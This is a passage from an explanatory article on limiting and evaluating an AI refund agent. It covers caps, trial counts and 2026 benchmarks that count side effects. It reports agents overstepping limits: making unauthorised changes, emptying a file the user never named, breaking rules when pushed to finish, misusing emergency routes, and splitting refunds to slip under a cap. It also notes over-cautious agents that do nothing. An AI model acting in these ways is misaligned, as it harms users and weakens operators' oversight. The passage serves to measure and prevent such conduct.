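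A second setting puts all the rules into log-only mode at once, so even those the operator has marked as active don't block any action. A test refund of 200.01 dollars would reveal that this setting had been left on by mistake.

Loosening a limit requires a live trial, during which the other limits should keep the possible loss small. The retailer might begin with a cap of 50 dollars per refund, then raise it to 100 and finally to 200. With 40 refunds an hour and two hours to detect a mistake, the most it can lose at each stage is 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 dollars.

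Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next, because larger refunds may go wrong for different reasons. Before raising the cap from 100 to 200, the retailer should look at the refunds in that range that people have already reviewed. There are only about 14 a day, so collecting 300 takes three weeks and collecting 3,000 takes seven months.

### Six measures

Suppose the retailer runs the full design for 30 days and receives 6,000 refund requests. These results are invented:

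| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | The worst total that the limits allow, from calculation | 12,000 dollars without a hold |
| Average harm | All losses divided by all tasks, including the harmless ones | 600 dollars / 6,000 = 10 cents |
| Task completion | Share of tasks that end correctly with no unwanted changes | 5,940 of 6,000, or 99% |
| Time | From request to result, including holds and waits for a person | Median of 4 hours |
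| False alarms | Correct actions stopped, divided by all correct actions | 55 of 5,983, or 0.9% |
| Interruptions | Requests to a person per day | 2 |

The largest possible loss is calculated from the limits on the agent's actions, so a month without incidents does not lower it. Tests can only confirm that each of those limits works.

The other measures can mislead on their own. An agent that does nothing, for example, breaks no rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, the model that obeyed the most prohibitions (95.2%) ranked only 14th of 16 overall. An agent that asks about everything also looks safe if the evaluation doesn't count its questions.

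A cap can make little difference to average harm. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulates a refund agent in five customer-service situations. A fixed cap that allowed about 75% of the agent's authority, on the paper's scale, reduced the average loss from $302 to $287. A system that allowed actions according to a risk budget preserved 77% of the authority at one setting and reduced the average loss to $147. The researchers chose the situations and the losses, so the amounts mean little outside the simulation. The comparison is still a useful model because it shows both the harm and the lost freedom at each setting.

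### How few trials can mislead

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures at 200 refunds a day |
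|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days |

A claim that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tries therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that manage networks, uses the same rule to set its number of runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact number of clean trials for a 1% rate as 299. A weaker claim needs fewer trials. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean trials support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

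If one of n trials fails, the highest plausible failure rate is about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of the 3,000 needed with no failures. A tester who fixes the cause of the failure and still wants to make the original claim has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The trials must also differ from one another, because running one refund request 3,000 times shows only how reliably the agent handles that request. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. Zero failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of 14%, while zero in 2,000 is compatible with 0.15%.

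Comparing two designs takes fewer trials if both face the same planted slips. Suppose design A misses 12 of 100 slips and design B misses 5. If each design faced a different set of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose both faced the same set, and B stopped eight slips that A missed while A stopped only one that B missed. If the designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

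Even an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds will fail about 73 times a year at this retailer, so it still needs the cap.

### Benchmarks that count side effects

Most benchmarks for agents score only whether the agent finished the task, but several from 2026 also check what else it changed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as a violation. Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included a violation. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the eleven models also added a comment to an internal ticket. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first.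 Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included a violation.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 tasks. One task is to write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and is safe to run twice. An agent made its script safe to rerun by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to touch. On average, four models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for.

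In *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 50 long tasks from the procedures of a payments company. A program checked whether the agent had produced the requested result and obeyed the rules throughout. In four runs, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the goal with enough cash in reserve at the end, but the reserve had fallen below the required minimum along the way.

| Test | Model | Reached the goal | Reached it without a recorded violation |
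|---|---|---|---|
| SABench | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| SABench | DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 67.7% |
| VeriHarm-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 41.1% |
| VeriHarm-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 44.7% |
| BizAgentBench | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| BizAgentBench | GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |

Claude Opus 5 did harm in more than half of its successful coding runs but broke no rule in its successful payment runs. The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues rewrote ordinary tasks until a weaker model completed them harmfully, then kept the best examples. Their 37% therefore shows that a run can succeed and still do harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday work. Three reviewers judged 25 of the tasks and found 84% valid, so some of the recorded harms may be debatable.

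The two SABench rows are a fairer comparison because both models did the same tasks. The models reached the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of all runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Someone who chose between them by task completion alone would miss this difference. Differences can be larger in coding. *SNARE* (2026) reports out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of 10,000 harmless coding runs, with rates that varied almost twelvefold between combinations of agent and model.

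SABench also tested a safeguard on 115 of the harder tasks, instructing three models to ask before making any external change or changing anything the user had not named. For GPT-5.4, runs with a violation fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but runs that met the goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. The second drop would probably be smaller in real use, because the test had no user to answer and a question ended the task. When the model was instead asked to list its intended changes first, 91.3% of runs met the goal, but 13.0% still had a violation.

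The wording of the instructions can change the results. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not finish without breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs. The figure rose to 43.6% when the researchers told the agent not to stop until it had finished and prompted it again each time it stopped. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen.

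Stating an agent's scope in its prompt can lower the rate of unrequested actions in a test. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), one benchmark recorded a rate of 0% for Claude Code when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and 17.1% when researchers removed that statement. A company should therefore test its agent with the instructions and kinds of requests it will receive in real use.

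### Signs that a limit is wrong

Once the agent is in use, its operators can check the logs for signs that a limit needs changing. Frequent overrides are the easiest sign to find. If staff approve 59 of every 60 refunds above the cap without changing them, the cap is probably too low, or the staff have stopped reading the requests. To find out which, the operators can plant a few wrong refunds among the requests and see whether staff catch them. A limit that never stops anything may be too high, as Citigroup's was.

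An agent that splits work to fit under a cap leaves a cluster of amounts just below the cap. If the retailer normally makes about as many refunds between 190 and 200 dollars as between 180 and 190, and the number between 190 and 200 suddenly triples, someone should look for orders with several refunds. If the split refunds were correct, the cap may be too low.

Agents may also switch to another route. In a sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, the most common method was to use an emergency option after the normal one had failed, even though there was no emergency. Regular use of an emergency route without an emergency therefore suggests that the normal limit is too tight, the emergency route is too easy to use, or both.

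When users switch protection off, that is also a sign of a problem. Many Claude Code users skip all permission requests or write rules to avoid some of them. A company can count how many of its own users do this and ask which request annoyed them most. If it removes that request, users may leave the rest of the protection on.

The hardest sign to notice is a total that grows while every action passes its check. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may spend 100 dollars per purchase and 250 dollars a day. Three purchases of 90 dollars each pass the per-purchase limit but add up to 270 dollars, a violation that only a running total reveals.

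A total can also change after the harness has checked it. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than 250,000 dollars of past losses. The software checks the customer at 210,000 dollars and approves an automatic quote. A later document adds a claim of 75,000 dollars, but the software doesn't repeat the check. The refund agent would have the same fault if the harness approved a refund of 195 dollars and a later step added 12 dollars for postage. The harness should compare the final amount with the cap immediately before sending the money.
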